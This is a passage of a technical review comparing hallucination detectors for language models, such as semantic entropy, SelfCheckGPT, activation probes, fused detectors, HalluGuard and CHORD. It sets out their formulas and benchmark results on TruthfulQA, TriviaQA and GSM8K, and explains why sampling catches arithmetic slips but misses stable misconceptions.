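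A transfer test would also need a second factual benchmark, because probes can fail on new factual questions too. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) trained detectors on three general question sets, including TriviaQA, and tested them on biomedical questions. SAPLMA scored more than 10 points below the paper's own detector with all four models. If a probe trained on TruthfulQA failed on GSM8K, researchers could attribute the failure to mathematics only after checking that the same probe still worked on TriviaQA.

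*FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) offers a good model for the design. It fits each method on one of six sources in HaluBench, tests it on all six, and gives an interval for every result. One detector, Lookback Lens, lost 15 points on unfamiliar sources and fell to chance, while two others lost at most 1 point. For the trade-off, researchers could fit a probe $P$ and a reasoning checker $C$ on the same number of labelled answers from TruthfulQA, then repeat the process with GSM8K. For each training set, they would calculate

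$$D = (P_{\text{TruthfulQA}} - C_{\text{TruthfulQA}}) - (P_{\text{GSM8K}} - C_{\text{GSM8K}}).$$

$D$ measures how much the probe's lead shrinks between the benchmarks. For SAPLMA and self-evaluation with Qwen3-8B, it is 25.34 − 1.96 = 23.38 points. $D$ can be positive without the ranking reversing, so a comparison would also need to report both leads.

If a detector's input determines what it can catch, the probe should do better on TruthfulQA and the checker on GSM8K, regardless of which benchmark they were trained on. If training matters more, each detector should do best on the benchmark it was trained on, and the gap between the two should be small when they are trained on the same answers. The model would have to write out its reasoning on both benchmarks, since a one-sentence answer contains little for a checker to evaluate. Each test set would need about 100 wrong answers to distinguish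 a 6-point lead from chance, and repeating the test with several random splits would show how much the result depends on the training sample.

Comparing AUROCs would be safer than comparing verdicts at a fixed threshold. In *HalluScan* (2026), 93% of answers to scientific questions were wrong, compared with 2.5% of answers to commonsense questions, and these error rates largely determined whether a threshold tuned on one subject worked on another. The experiment should also report results separately by type of error, as *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) recommends. That paper finds that internal states are least useful when a model recalls a false answer by the same process as a true one. If the probe's lead on TruthfulQA came mainly from such errors, that would suggest the probe had learned something other than the model's uncertainty, possibly the wording.

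## Why repeated sampling catches arithmetic slips and misses common misconceptions

Sampling-based detectors need no labelled answers, so training cannot explain why they do better on one benchmark than on another. They flag answers that vary across samples, on the assumption that a model repeats answers it has learned and varies its guesses. They can catch many arithmetic slips because the result changes from sample to sample, but they miss popular misconceptions because the model repeats the same wrong answer.

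### From several answers to one score

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. Suppose we are checking the answer G12D, and five more samples give G12C three times and G12D twice.

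SelfCheckGPT compares the answer with each sample. One version uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another. It splits the answer into sentences and finds the probability $c_{jk}$ that sample $k$ contradicts sentence $j$. Li and colleagues average these probabilities over the $K$ samples and take the worst sentence:

$$\text{SelfCheckGPT-NLI} = \max_j \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_{jk}.$$

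If the classifier returns 0.9 for samples that name the other target and 0.02 for samples that name the same one, G12D scores (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.02) / 5 = 0.55. G12C would score 0.37. Another version replaces the classifier with a language model that checks whether each sample supports the sentence.

Length-normalised entropy uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its own samples. If sample $k$ has $T_k$ tokens and a total log-probability of $\ell_k$, the score is

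$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\ell_k}{T_k}.$$

The score rises when the model spreads its probability over many continuations, even if they all mean the same thing. For example, the model may split its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", which are the same answer.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed to solve this problem, first groups the samples by meaning. Two samples belong to the same cluster if each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false. If cluster $c$ holds a share $p_c$ of the samples,

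$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

The five sotorasib samples form two clusters by meaning, with shares of 3/5 and 2/5, so their entropy is 0.67. The entropy would be 0 if all five samples had the same meaning, and ln 5, or 1.61, if each had a different one. The shares can also be calculated by weighting each sample by its probability.

Neither entropy formula includes the answer being checked. Semantic entropy is therefore 0.67 whether the model's main answer was G12C or G12D, while SelfCheckGPT gives the wrong answer a higher risk. Both entropies measure how uncertain the model is about a question, so they indicate only indirectly whether a particular answer is wrong.

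### A slip and a misconception

Suppose a word problem takes six steps and a model gets each step right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The solution is right with probability 0.95⁶, or 73.5%. Slips can occur at any step and change the result in many ways, so wrong answers usually differ from one another. If two wrong solutions reach the same number 10% of the time, a wrong answer disagrees with 0.735 + 0.265 × 0.9 = 97% of other samples. A right answer disagrees with only 26.5%, so a detector can easily tell the two apart by comparing an answer with other samples.

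If nine samples in ten repeat the misconception that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, that wrong answer disagrees with about a tenth of the samples. A true answer that the model gives nine times in ten disagrees with the same share, and the semantic entropy is 0.33 in both cases. If the detector is checking the one true reply about knuckles, that reply disagrees with most of the samples and gets a high risk score. On such questions the detector can do worse than guessing, and drawing more samples would not help.

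Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They exclude misconceptions learned from training data and systematic failures of reasoning. For example, a model that leaves out the number of dogs every time would look as consistent as one that had solved the problem. Whether sampling can detect an error therefore depends more on whether the error recurs across samples than on whether it is factual or logical.

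### How much stability matters

*Too Consistent to Detect* measured the difference on two factual benchmarks, TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ. For each wrong answer, the researchers drew 15 more samples and called the error stable only if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. They then tested each detector separately on equal numbers of stable and unstable errors. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, on TriviaQA answers from Llama 3.1 8B.

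| Detector | Stable errors | Unstable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 52.2 | 92.3 |
| Token probability | 62.4 | 84.6 |
| Self-evaluation | 68.4 | 80.2 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 79.2 | 92.7 |

The result for semantic entropy follows largely from its definition, since it measures disagreement among samples and can't flag an error when they all agree. The other rows are more informative, because the probe loses only 13.5 points, compared with 40 for semantic entropy.

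The share of stable errors may also grow as models improve. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer unstable errors but about as many stable ones, or slightly more. If that continues, sampling will catch a shrinking share of mistakes.

Popular misconceptions are probably not the main source of stable errors on these benchmarks. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error. If most of these errors were popular misconceptions, two models trained on similar human writing should share more of them, although the overlap may also be low because Llama, the larger model, knew more of the answers.

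*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan et al., 2026) found a similar split with a looser definition. The researchers drew three answers to each question from two ordinary language models and two diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many steps. They counted a question as wrong if none of the three answers contained the reference answer. They called the error "Ghost" if at least two answers agreed and "Flickering" if all three differed. One diffusion model answered baseball all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, but the correct answer is football. When asked who composed *The Mission*, it answered "various", James Horner and The Doors, but the correct answer is Ennio Morricone.

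Disagreement between the answers detected Flickering errors with an AUROC of 80 to 96%, and Ghost errors with 34 to 55%. Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that this is nearly circular, because they used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them. They therefore kept the two groups fixed and tried measuring differences in the wording of the full responses. These measures still detected Flickering errors better than Ghost errors, by 13 to 29 points, in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but they used the same three responses as the sorting. When the researchers sorted errors with nine samples and scored them with nine others, the gap remained on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but nearly disappeared on PopQA. They could run this check on only one model, with 50 questions per dataset.

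In a stricter test on the two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, Darshan and colleagues trained a classifier on how a single answer took shape, such as how early the model settled on each token and how confident it was beforehand. Ghost errors were still harder for this classifier to detect, even though it does not compare answers. The gap was 9 to 12 points with LLaDA and 4 to 16 with Dream, though only one of Dream's three gaps was statistically significant. The classifier's AUROC on Ghost errors was 60 to 79%, so a stable error can leave traces that sampling misses.

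Whether an error is stable depends heavily on the model. LLaDA and Dream both failed on 347 questions, and on 181 of these LLaDA made a Ghost error while Dream made a Flickering one. When asked for Charles Dickens's unfinished last novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers. The share of stable errors also depends on the test for whether two answers match. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, it was 77% when Darshan and colleagues compared words and 42% when they required each answer to entail the other. Neither this study nor *Too Consistent to Detect* covered TruthfulQA or GSM8K, the two benchmarks central to the trade-off, so the proportions there are unknown.

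### SelfCheckGPT on three benchmarks

TruthfulQA's focus on misconceptions suggests that it contains many stable errors. If so, sampling should do worse there than on TriviaQA, even though both test facts. The table gives SelfCheckGPT's AUROC in per cent. The figures from Li and colleagues are for the NLI version, while Song and colleagues do not specify the version.

| Study | Model | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
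|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 92.01 | 66.56 | 83.26 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 84.52 | 66.26 | 82.58 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 83.57 | 66.56 | 65.09 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 82.57 | 67.08 | 53.71 |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 74.65 | 55.08 | 67.98 |
| Song and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | 73.22 | 52.95 | 62.36 |

SelfCheckGPT scored 15 to 25 points lower on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA with all six models. With Llama-3.1-8B, the two factual benchmarks are 25 points apart, while TriviaQA and GSM8K are only 9 points apart. The gap between the factual benchmarks is also the larger one with three other models, including both that Song and colleagues tested. Like the self-evaluation results, these are evidence against a simple divide between facts and logic.

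The two Qwen3 models are exceptions, because SelfCheckGPT did as badly on GSM8K as on TruthfulQA, or worse. A cruder detector, which measures how many words the samples share, reached 71.98% and 66.40% on the same GSM8K samples, so the samples differed in ways that the NLI classifier missed. The classifier reads at most 512 tokens at a time and may not have read the end of long solutions, where the final answer usually is. Stronger models may also make fewer random slips, which would leave a larger share of problems that they misread the same way each time, but this alone would not explain the cruder detector's higher scores. The Qwen3 models probably also made few errors on GSM8K, which would make both detectors' scores imprecise.

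Tong and colleagues found a different order with Llama 3.1 8B, where SelfCheckGPT scored 74.7% on TriviaQA and 79.0% on GSM8K. Their TriviaQA prompts included documents, which may explain the lower score there, since a model that misreads the same document each time will repeat its mistake.

### Why semantic entropy fails on GSM8K

Semantic entropy should also catch scattered slips, but with Llama-3.1-8B it scored only 51.51% on GSM8K in Li and colleagues' tests and 50.3% in Tong and colleagues'. It reached about 71% on TriviaQA in both studies. Song and colleagues' GSM8K results were slightly better, at 57 to 58%, but still far below their 74 to 76% on TriviaQA.

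One possible cause is that entropy scores the question, not the particular answer. In the six-step example, every problem was equally hard, so entropy would be about the same for right and wrong answers and its AUROC would be close to 50%. But real problems vary in difficulty. Suppose the model gets each step right 99% of the time on half of the problems and 80% of the time on the other half. With six steps each, it solves 94% of the easy problems and 26% of the hard ones. About 93% of its wrong answers come from hard problems, compared with 22% of its right ones. A score that only distinguished hard problems from easy ones would have an AUROC of about 85%.

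A detector can work on GSM8K even if it gives every answer to a question the same score. All four detectors in Li and colleagues' comparison table do this, but only semantic entropy performs near chance.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 51.51 | 50.33 | 54.70 | 54.05 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 76.06 | 76.15 | 67.37 | 66.09 |
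| Lexical similarity | 72.32 | 71.67 | 71.98 | 66.40 |
| EigenScore | 66.23 | 67.84 | 72.88 | 67.67 |

The results for length-normalised entropy call for caution for two reasons. First, with Qwen3-8B, its score is identical to perplexity's on GSM8K and most of the other datasets, probably because Li and colleagues' software uses the probabilities of the single main answer when those of the samples are missing. Second, their printed formula does not divide by length. If the stored log-probabilities are totals, long solutions get high scores simply because they are long, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions. Neither problem affects lexical similarity, which compares the samples' words, so the first candidate cause cannot explain why semantic entropy fell to chance.

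The clustering is another possible explanation. Li and colleagues compare whole solutions, and two correct solutions rarely entail each other in full. For the problem about Natalia's clips, one solution might say that she sold 24 clips in May and 72 in total, while another adds 48 to half of 48 and gives only the total. Both are right, but an entailment model may put them in separate clusters because one includes a statement that the other lacks. If each of the five samples forms its own cluster with equal weight, the entropy is 1.61 whether the samples give the same final number or five different numbers.

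Weighting the samples by probability does not solve this. Suppose five solutions in separate clusters have total log-probabilities of −20, −25, −27, −30 and −32. The first gets 99% of the weight, and the entropy falls to 0.05, close to the value of 0 for perfect agreement. The score then depends on how much more probable the top solution is than the others, and hardly at all on whether the five solutions reach the same answer.

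Farquhar and colleagues found this kind of failure even in short answers. When they asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The method put these in different clusters and wrongly flagged the answer. They warn that equivalence is harder to apply to long passages, which may agree on some points and differ on others. For biographies, they therefore split the text into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions.

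They tested semantic entropy on mathematics using SVAMP, but with answers about a sentence long. The method averaged 79.0% across five datasets, including SVAMP, compared with 69.1% for an entropy measure that ignores meaning. In Li and colleagues' tests, where the models wrote out their working, semantic entropy scored between 50 and 69% on SVAMP. These lower scores fit the clustering explanation, but they are weak evidence because the 79.0% average also covers four factual datasets and the two studies used different models.

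A direct test would be to keep only the final number from each stored GSM8K sample and recompute the entropy. All solutions ending in 72 would then form one cluster, whatever their reasoning. None of these studies reports that result for GSM8K. If the score rose to around 75%, the clustering would be the main cause of the low score. If it stayed near 50%, the model would have to be repeating the same errors across samples, which is hard to reconcile with SelfCheckGPT's 83% on the same samples from Llama-3.1-8B.

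The failure also helps explain why SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy rank differently on TruthfulQA and GSM8K in Song and colleagues' results. With Qwen2.5-7B, semantic entropy scored 10 points higher than SelfCheckGPT on TruthfulQA and 10 points lower on GSM8K. It probably scored lower on GSM8K because the two detectors compare long solutions differently. In Li and colleagues' tests, however, SelfCheckGPT scored higher on TruthfulQA with all four models.

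### Biographies and competition mathematics

In *SelfCheckAgent*, Muhammed, Rabby and Auer (2025) compared consistency checks on biographies and difficult mathematics. The biographies came from WikiBio and consisted of 238 passages by GPT-3.5, in which people had marked each of the 1,908 sentences as accurate or inaccurate. For mathematics, GPT-4o wrote five solutions to each of 998 AIME competition problems, and they checked one of the five against a human solution. Only 137 of the checked solutions were accurate.

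The ranking measure is the correlation between a detector's scores and the labels, multiplied by 100. It fell from 78.32 on biographies to 30.08 on mathematics for the version of SelfCheckGPT that prompts GPT-3.5 to make the comparison, and from 74.14 to 5.32 for the NLI version. Both versions looked for disagreement among the same solutions, so the large difference between them on mathematics suggests that the comparison tool is again part of the problem.

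They also report the area under the precision-recall curve, once for finding wrong answers and once for finding right ones. *SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, concludes that the methods are good at detecting wrong solutions but struggle to confirm right ones. Much of this contrast comes from the error rate. Since 86% of the solutions were wrong, random scores would get about 86% for finding wrong solutions and 14% for finding right ones. The NLI version scored 87.64% and 17.45%, barely better than guessing at either task. The prompted version scored 95.66% and 56.95%, well above guessing at both.

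Even a perfect comparison of final answers would separate right answers from wrong ones less well on AIME than on GSM8K. If a model solved every problem with probability 0.14 and two wrong solutions matched 10% of the time, a right answer would disagree with 86% of the other samples and a wrong one with 91%. In the six-step example, where the model was right 73.5% of the time, the figures were 26.5% and 97%. Sampling therefore catches slips best on problems the model usually solves.

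## Whether combining signals removes the trade-off

Repeated sampling misses errors that the model makes every time, but a detector that reads activations or checks written steps may catch some of them. Combining detectors could therefore catch more errors than any one of them alone. The benefit depends on how often the detectors are wrong about the same answers and how much weight each one gets.

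Suppose the scores of two detectors follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. On average, wrong answers score $d_1$ higher than right ones with the first detector and $d_2$ higher with the second. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two scores among answers with the same label. Adding the scores gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_1 + d_2}{2\sqrt{1+\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. A single detector with $d = 1$ has an AUROC of 76%. Two such detectors reach 84% together if $\rho$ is 0, but only 77% if it is 0.8. If the second detector is useless on some kind of question, so that $d_2 = 0$, and $\rho$ is 0, the sum scores 69%, which is worse than the first detector alone. A combination that works on both facts and mathematics may therefore need different weights for each.

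### A detector that compares answers with reasoning

Song and colleagues' fused detector sets the weight separately for each question. The language model first answers the question directly, then answers it again with written steps. Finally, it guesses a question that would lead to its direct answer. If the guess is far from the original question, the answer may not fit what the user asked.

The software splits the written steps into short units at words such as "therefore" and "because", and wherever a new fact appears. The language model turns each unit into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small network processes these embeddings in order and condenses them into one list, $h_{\text{CoT}}$. Another part of the network compares representations of the original question, the direct answer and the guessed question, and produces a set of lists, $H_{\text{main}}$.

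A gate then sets the strength of the reasoning:

$$g = \operatorname{sigmoid}(\text{FFN}(H_{\text{main}})), \qquad \hat h_{\text{CoT}} = g \cdot h_{\text{CoT}}.$$

FFN is a small trained network. If $g$ is 0.1, the reasoning enters the next stage at a tenth of its strength. Since $g$ depends only on $H_{\text{main}}$, the content of the written steps doesn't affect their weight.

The next stage, cross-attention, is meant to match parts of the answer with relevant parts of the reasoning. A final classifier then uses the result to judge whether the answer is hallucinated. In one example from Song and colleagues, the answer states that everyone in Ireland speaks Irish, while the reasoning mentions that the country has two official languages and that English is widely spoken. The attention weights are high on the conflicting words.

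The printed equations do not quite describe this behaviour. Attention divides a total weight of 1 among the available items, and here the only item is the list $\hat h_{\text{CoT}}$, so it always gets the full weight. Unless the network also passes $H_{\text{main}}$ on by another route, the internal states could affect the result only through $g$. The Irish example has separate weights for separate words, so the software probably keeps the units separate at this stage.

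The table compares the fused detector's AUROC, in per cent, with that of the best of the five rivals on each benchmark. The best rival was HaloScope on the two factual benchmarks and V-STaR on GSM8K.

| Model | Detector | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fused | 84.03 | 85.68 | 79.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Best rival | 79.31 | 81.52 | 76.55 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Fused | 82.42 | 79.46 | 76.83 |
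| Llama-2-7B-chat | Best rival | 78.64 | 77.40 | 74.38 |

With Qwen, the gains are 4.72 points on TruthfulQA and 2.60 on GSM8K. The GSM8K gain is uncertain because, for both models, the margins that Song and colleagues give for the two detectors overlap. They also ran the main comparison at a temperature of 0.8, where their own detector did best.

### Whether fusion or labelled training explains the gains

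The fused detector learns from labelled answers. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy use no labels, and HaloScope uses only 100 labelled pairs to choose its settings. With more labels, a detector can learn what wrong answers to a particular benchmark look like, including hints such as whether an answer opens with "no".

Song and colleagues' ablation is the best evidence that fusion itself helps. Performance fell when they removed the internal states, the written reasoning or the guessed question from the detector. On TruthfulQA, the full detector beat its best component by 4.12 points. That component therefore scored 79.91% if the figure is for Qwen, or 78.30% if it is for Llama, about level with HaloScope either way. If the reduced versions were trained on the same labels, the labels alone did not produce the improvement on TruthfulQA.

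However, the extra inputs may help simply because the step-by-step answer is a second attempt at the question, not because they expose a conflict between internal states and logic. If the detector is judging the direct answer, a GSM8K solution that ends in a different number is a strong sign of an error, even if nothing checks the steps. Replacing the written reasoning with a second direct answer would show how much of the gain comes from having another attempt.

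On GSM8K, the most useful comparison for the fused detector would be a probe of similar size that reads only activations and trains on the same labels. The OpenHalDet tests used different models and labels, so they cannot show whether SAPLMA is better than the fused detector. But in those tests, SAPLMA exceeded 80% on both TruthfulQA and GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, without taking any reasoning text as input.

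It is also unclear whether Song and colleagues trained one detector on all three benchmarks or a separate one for each. A single detector would have to learn when to give the reasoning more weight. Separate detectors could each use one fixed weight for every question, which would help users little when the type of question is unknown.

### Adding a second score on GSM8K

Tong and colleagues tried a simpler kind of fusion. They took the scores of two finished detectors and trained a logistic regression to combine them:

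$$\text{risk} = \operatorname{sigmoid}(a + b\,P + c\,U).$$

Here $P$ is the score from keyword perturbation, $U$ is the score from SelfCheckGPT with 20 samples, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants learned in training. A trained detector looks more reliable on its training answers than it would on new ones. The constants were therefore fitted to scores for answers the perturbation detector had not been trained on, and the combination was tested on a separate fifth of the data.

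In the fusion experiment, combining perturbation with SelfCheckGPT scored 82.1% on GSM8K, 3.8 points above SelfCheckGPT alone (78.3%), the better of the two detectors. Perturbation's score in that experiment is uncertain because the table gives 73.2% with Llama, while the gain stated in the text implies 76.2%. In the main comparison with Llama, perturbation alone scored 74.7% and the best hidden-state probe 80.6%, but those figures come from different divisions of the data.

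The result was also 82.1% when Mistral or Qwen supplied the perturbation scores. This is weaker confirmation than three separate tests would be, because all three versions used the same GSM8K answers and SelfCheckGPT scores.

Other combinations helped less, and some made performance worse. The table shows results, in per cent, for the better single detector and the combination on each test. "Scores" means that a logistic regression combined the two detectors' final scores, and "features" means that one classifier received both detectors' inputs.

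| Perturbation combined with | Benchmark | Model | Better alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, scores | GSM8K | Llama | 78.3 | 82.1 |
| Hidden-state probe, scores | GSM8K | Llama | 73.6 | 74.7 |
| Hidden-state probe, features | GSM8K | Llama | 75.0 | 73.7 |
| Hidden-state probe, features | GSM8K | Qwen | 73.7 | 75.8 |
| Hidden-state probe, features | TriviaQA | Llama | 93.6 | 93.5 |
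| Hidden-state probe, features | TriviaQA | Qwen | 90.2 | 86.6 |

The perturbation detector already includes information from hidden states, so a hidden-state probe probably repeats much of it. SelfCheckGPT adds different information by checking whether the model gives the same answer again. But adding it did not improve detection on ScientistQA, and Tong and colleagues report no comparable result for TriviaQA. Their experiment therefore supports combining the perturbation detector with SelfCheckGPT on mathematics, but it does not show that one combination works for both mathematics and facts.

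### HalluGuard's fixed sum

HalluGuard combines its signals without training a classifier on labelled answers. Its score is

$$\text{HalluGuard} = \det(K) + \log \sigma_{\max} - \log \kappa^2.$$

Zeng and colleagues use the determinant as a proxy for flawed knowledge and the terms in $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\kappa$ as a proxy for unstable reasoning.

HalluGuard's best reported AUROCs are 84.59% on RAGTruth, whose answers draw on supplied documents, 81.76% on MATH-500 and 77.05% on TruthfulQA. It beat the eleven competing methods on all three benchmarks, and training on benchmark labels cannot explain this. However, the RAGTruth result comes from QwQ-32B and the TruthfulQA result from a Mistral model, so the differences between the three scores are not due to the benchmarks alone.

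The RAGTruth figure is based on ROUGE labels, and the same test gave 71.82% with a judge's labels. On GSM8K, also with a judge's labels, HalluGuard scored between 60 and 64% on answers from four Llama models. It was the best detector in that comparison, but a user relying on it would still miss many errors.

The formula gives every term the same weight on every question. Zeng and colleagues derive the terms from limits on two kinds of error, but those limits contain unknown constants that depend on the model and the task, so they do not imply equal weights. Their correlations also suggest that the weights should differ between benchmarks, since the determinant was more informative on SQuAD and the other part was more informative on MATH-500.

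The terms are also on different scales, because the determinant is not logarithmic and the others are. Doubling every entry in a ten-by-ten matrix $K$ would multiply its determinant by 1,024 but leave $\kappa$, a ratio of eigenvalues, unchanged. Zeng and colleagues add calibration layers, trained without hallucination labels, to put different language models on a comparable scale. These layers may keep determinants from being much larger for one model than for another, but they do not justify giving one unit of the determinant the same weight as one unit of $\log\sigma_{\max}$.

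Even the signs in HalluGuard's score are hard to justify. In the theory, instability grows with both $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\kappa$, but the score rises with $\sigma_{\max}$ and falls with $\kappa$, so one term has the wrong sign whether a high score means high or low risk. HalluGuard may still work well in practice, but its results would then be evidence for the formula's usefulness rather than for the theory. Fitting the weights and signs on some benchmarks and testing them on others would show whether the fixed sum is close to the best weighted sum.

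### Choosing a detector by question type

One could run HaloScope on factual questions and V-STaR on mathematical ones instead of combining scores. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found that no uncertainty measure worked as a universal detector. It recommends choosing a measure based on the task, the measure's performance on validation data, how much access one has to the model, and the computing budget.

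In Song and colleagues' results for Qwen, a chooser that always identified the type of question correctly would only match the "best rival" figures in the table above, which the fused detector beats. A real chooser would need a classifier for question types, and labelled answers of each type to find out which detector works best on that type.

A combined detector would also need scores on a common scale. Suppose a factual detector scores a wrong answer 0.9 and a right one 0.6, while a mathematical detector scores a wrong answer 0.5 and a right one 0.2. Each has an AUROC of 100% on its own questions. When the answers are pooled, the right factual answer has a higher risk score than the wrong mathematical one, so only three of the four pairs of wrong and right answers are ranked correctly and the AUROC falls to 75%. A user who applied one threshold to all questions would also be unable to separate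 the wrong answers from the right ones.

The main attraction is that only one detector has to run on each question, which saves computation. In tests by Tong and colleagues on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, perturbation took an average of 2.65 seconds per answer. A faster version, which uses the model's attention to pick out the most promising words, took 1.68 seconds. Their combined detector had to run perturbation and also generate 20 extra answers for SelfCheckGPT.

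A system can also choose between signals based on the model's behaviour instead of the question's subject. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes a "gated cascade" that samples several answers and groups them by meaning. If there are two or more groups, it uses semantic entropy. If there is only one, semantic entropy is zero, so a trained classifier judges the answers by their token probabilities. This is a sensible way to handle a misconception the model repeats in every answer, provided the token probabilities still contain some sign of the error.

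The same rule could make detection worse on GSM8K. Whole solutions rarely form a single group, so the cascade would send nearly every problem to semantic entropy, which does poorly there. *From Tokens to Semantics* also describes a "stacked" classifier that always receives both kinds of signal. Like the cascade, it needs labelled training data.

The obvious clue to which detector to trust may matter little. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) combined two detectors of invented text in the output of Whisper, a speech-recognition model. One detector used features of the text and the other used internal states. The researchers expected recording length to indicate which one to trust, but a decision tree trained on the detectors' scores used length mainly for borderline cases. A plain logistic regression gave the best results.

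Questions that need both factual recall and reasoning are the hardest for a system that chooses one detector per question. For example, *The Guns of Navarone* came out 16 years after the end of the Second World War (1961 − 1945). If asked for that number, one model might misremember the film's date as 1963 and correctly calculate 18, while another might recall both dates but subtract incorrectly and answer 14. A detector that checks only the arithmetic would miss the first error, and one that checks only the facts would miss the second.

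Flagging an answer whenever either detector does would catch every error that either catches alone, but it would also raise more false alarms. If each detector flags 10% of correct answers, independently of the other, together they flag 19%. The user would still have to decide how much weight to give each detector's flag.

### Smaller gaps and unseen tasks

Song and colleagues treat high scores on both TruthfulQA and GSM8K as a sign that their detector has overcome the trade-off. With Qwen, its scores on the two benchmarks are 4.9 points apart, compared with 9.0 for HaloScope and 12.6 for V-STaR. But the perfect chooser would have a gap of only 2.8 points while doing worse than their detector on both benchmarks. A detector can also have a small gap because it is equally poor at both tasks. SAPLMA's gap was under 0.1 because it scored about 60% on each.

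Good scores on two benchmarks used in training also do not show that a detector has learned something general. Song and colleagues do not test theirs on a benchmark left out of its training. Tong and colleagues ran such a test for perturbation alone, training the detector on TriviaQA and testing it on DROP, a set of reading questions that often require arithmetic. With Llama, it still detected many errors on DROP, but its score was 70.9%, 21 points lower than the 91.9% it scored when trained on DROP itself.

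CHORD, a detector built by Deng and colleagues, has had broader tests of this kind. It uses only activations, but combines them across selected tokens and layers. It pads each list of activations with zeros where necessary, so that the lists have the same length for every model, and cuts each list into blocks. The blocks become points in a network, with links that depend on how far apart the blocks are in the answer and in the model, and on how similar their contents are. An attention mechanism passes information along these links, and a classifier estimates whether the answer is truthful.

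Deng and colleagues wanted a detector that works on language models it wasn't trained on. At each training step, they set one model aside and favoured changes to the detector that also improved its performance on that model. In the main test, they trained on models from two of three families (Llama, Qwen and Ministral) and tested on the third. In a second test, they kept the model fixed, trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh.

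The table gives the AUROCs for Qwen3-14B, in per cent. CoQA contains conversational questions about a text, MBPP contains short programming tasks, and xLAM contains requests that a model must turn into calls to software tools. InterrogateLLM, the strongest competing method overall, works backwards from the answer to the question, much like one part of the fused detector. Because InterrogateLLM needs no training, its scores are the same in both tests.

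| Benchmark | CHORD, new family | CHORD, new benchmark | SAPLMA, new family | SAPLMA, new benchmark | InterrogateLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 77.2 | 76.0 | 51.1 | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| HaluEval | 82.4 | 80.4 | 51.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| TriviaQA | 81.4 | 79.1 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 70.6 |
| CoQA | 80.7 | 79.2 | 53.9 | 65.9 | 70.1 |
| GSM8K | 83.9 | 80.1 | 52.9 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| MBPP | 72.5 | 70.5 | 49.2 | 63.4 | 69.0 |
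| xLAM | 87.2 | 83.4 | 53.7 | 71.6 | 74.4 |

CHORD beat InterrogateLLM on every benchmark in both tests. It also scored higher on GSM8K than on TruthfulQA without checking written steps as text, so a detector can do well on mathematics without a separate reasoning checker. Its average across all eight models in the main test was 80.4%. This fell to 70.8% when Deng and colleagues removed the attention between points, and to 72.7% when they trained without setting a model aside.

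CHORD's results are weakest on programming. Averaged over the eight models, it scored 73.4% on MBPP, only 4 points above InterrogateLLM, compared with leads of 10 points on GSM8K and 11 on xLAM. Deng and colleagues suggest that MBPP offers too little training data, and that whether code is correct depends on what happens when it runs. With Qwen3-14B, the lead shrank to 1.4 points when they left MBPP out of training.

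SAPLMA scored close to chance on a new family of models, whose activations are arranged differently. When the model stayed the same, it reached 70.8% on GSM8K after training on six other benchmarks. None of those six was mathematical, so even a simple probe can learn something from other tasks that carries over to mathematics. SAPLMA still scored lower than InterrogateLLM on every benchmark in the table.

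GSM8K is a harder test of transfer than TruthfulQA in this design, because leaving out TruthfulQA still leaves other factual questions in the training data. CHORD's 80.1% on GSM8K is therefore good evidence that it can work on an unfamiliar kind of task. Deng and colleagues caution that they never changed the model and the benchmark at the same time, as someone would when applying a ready-made detector to a new model and a new kind of question.
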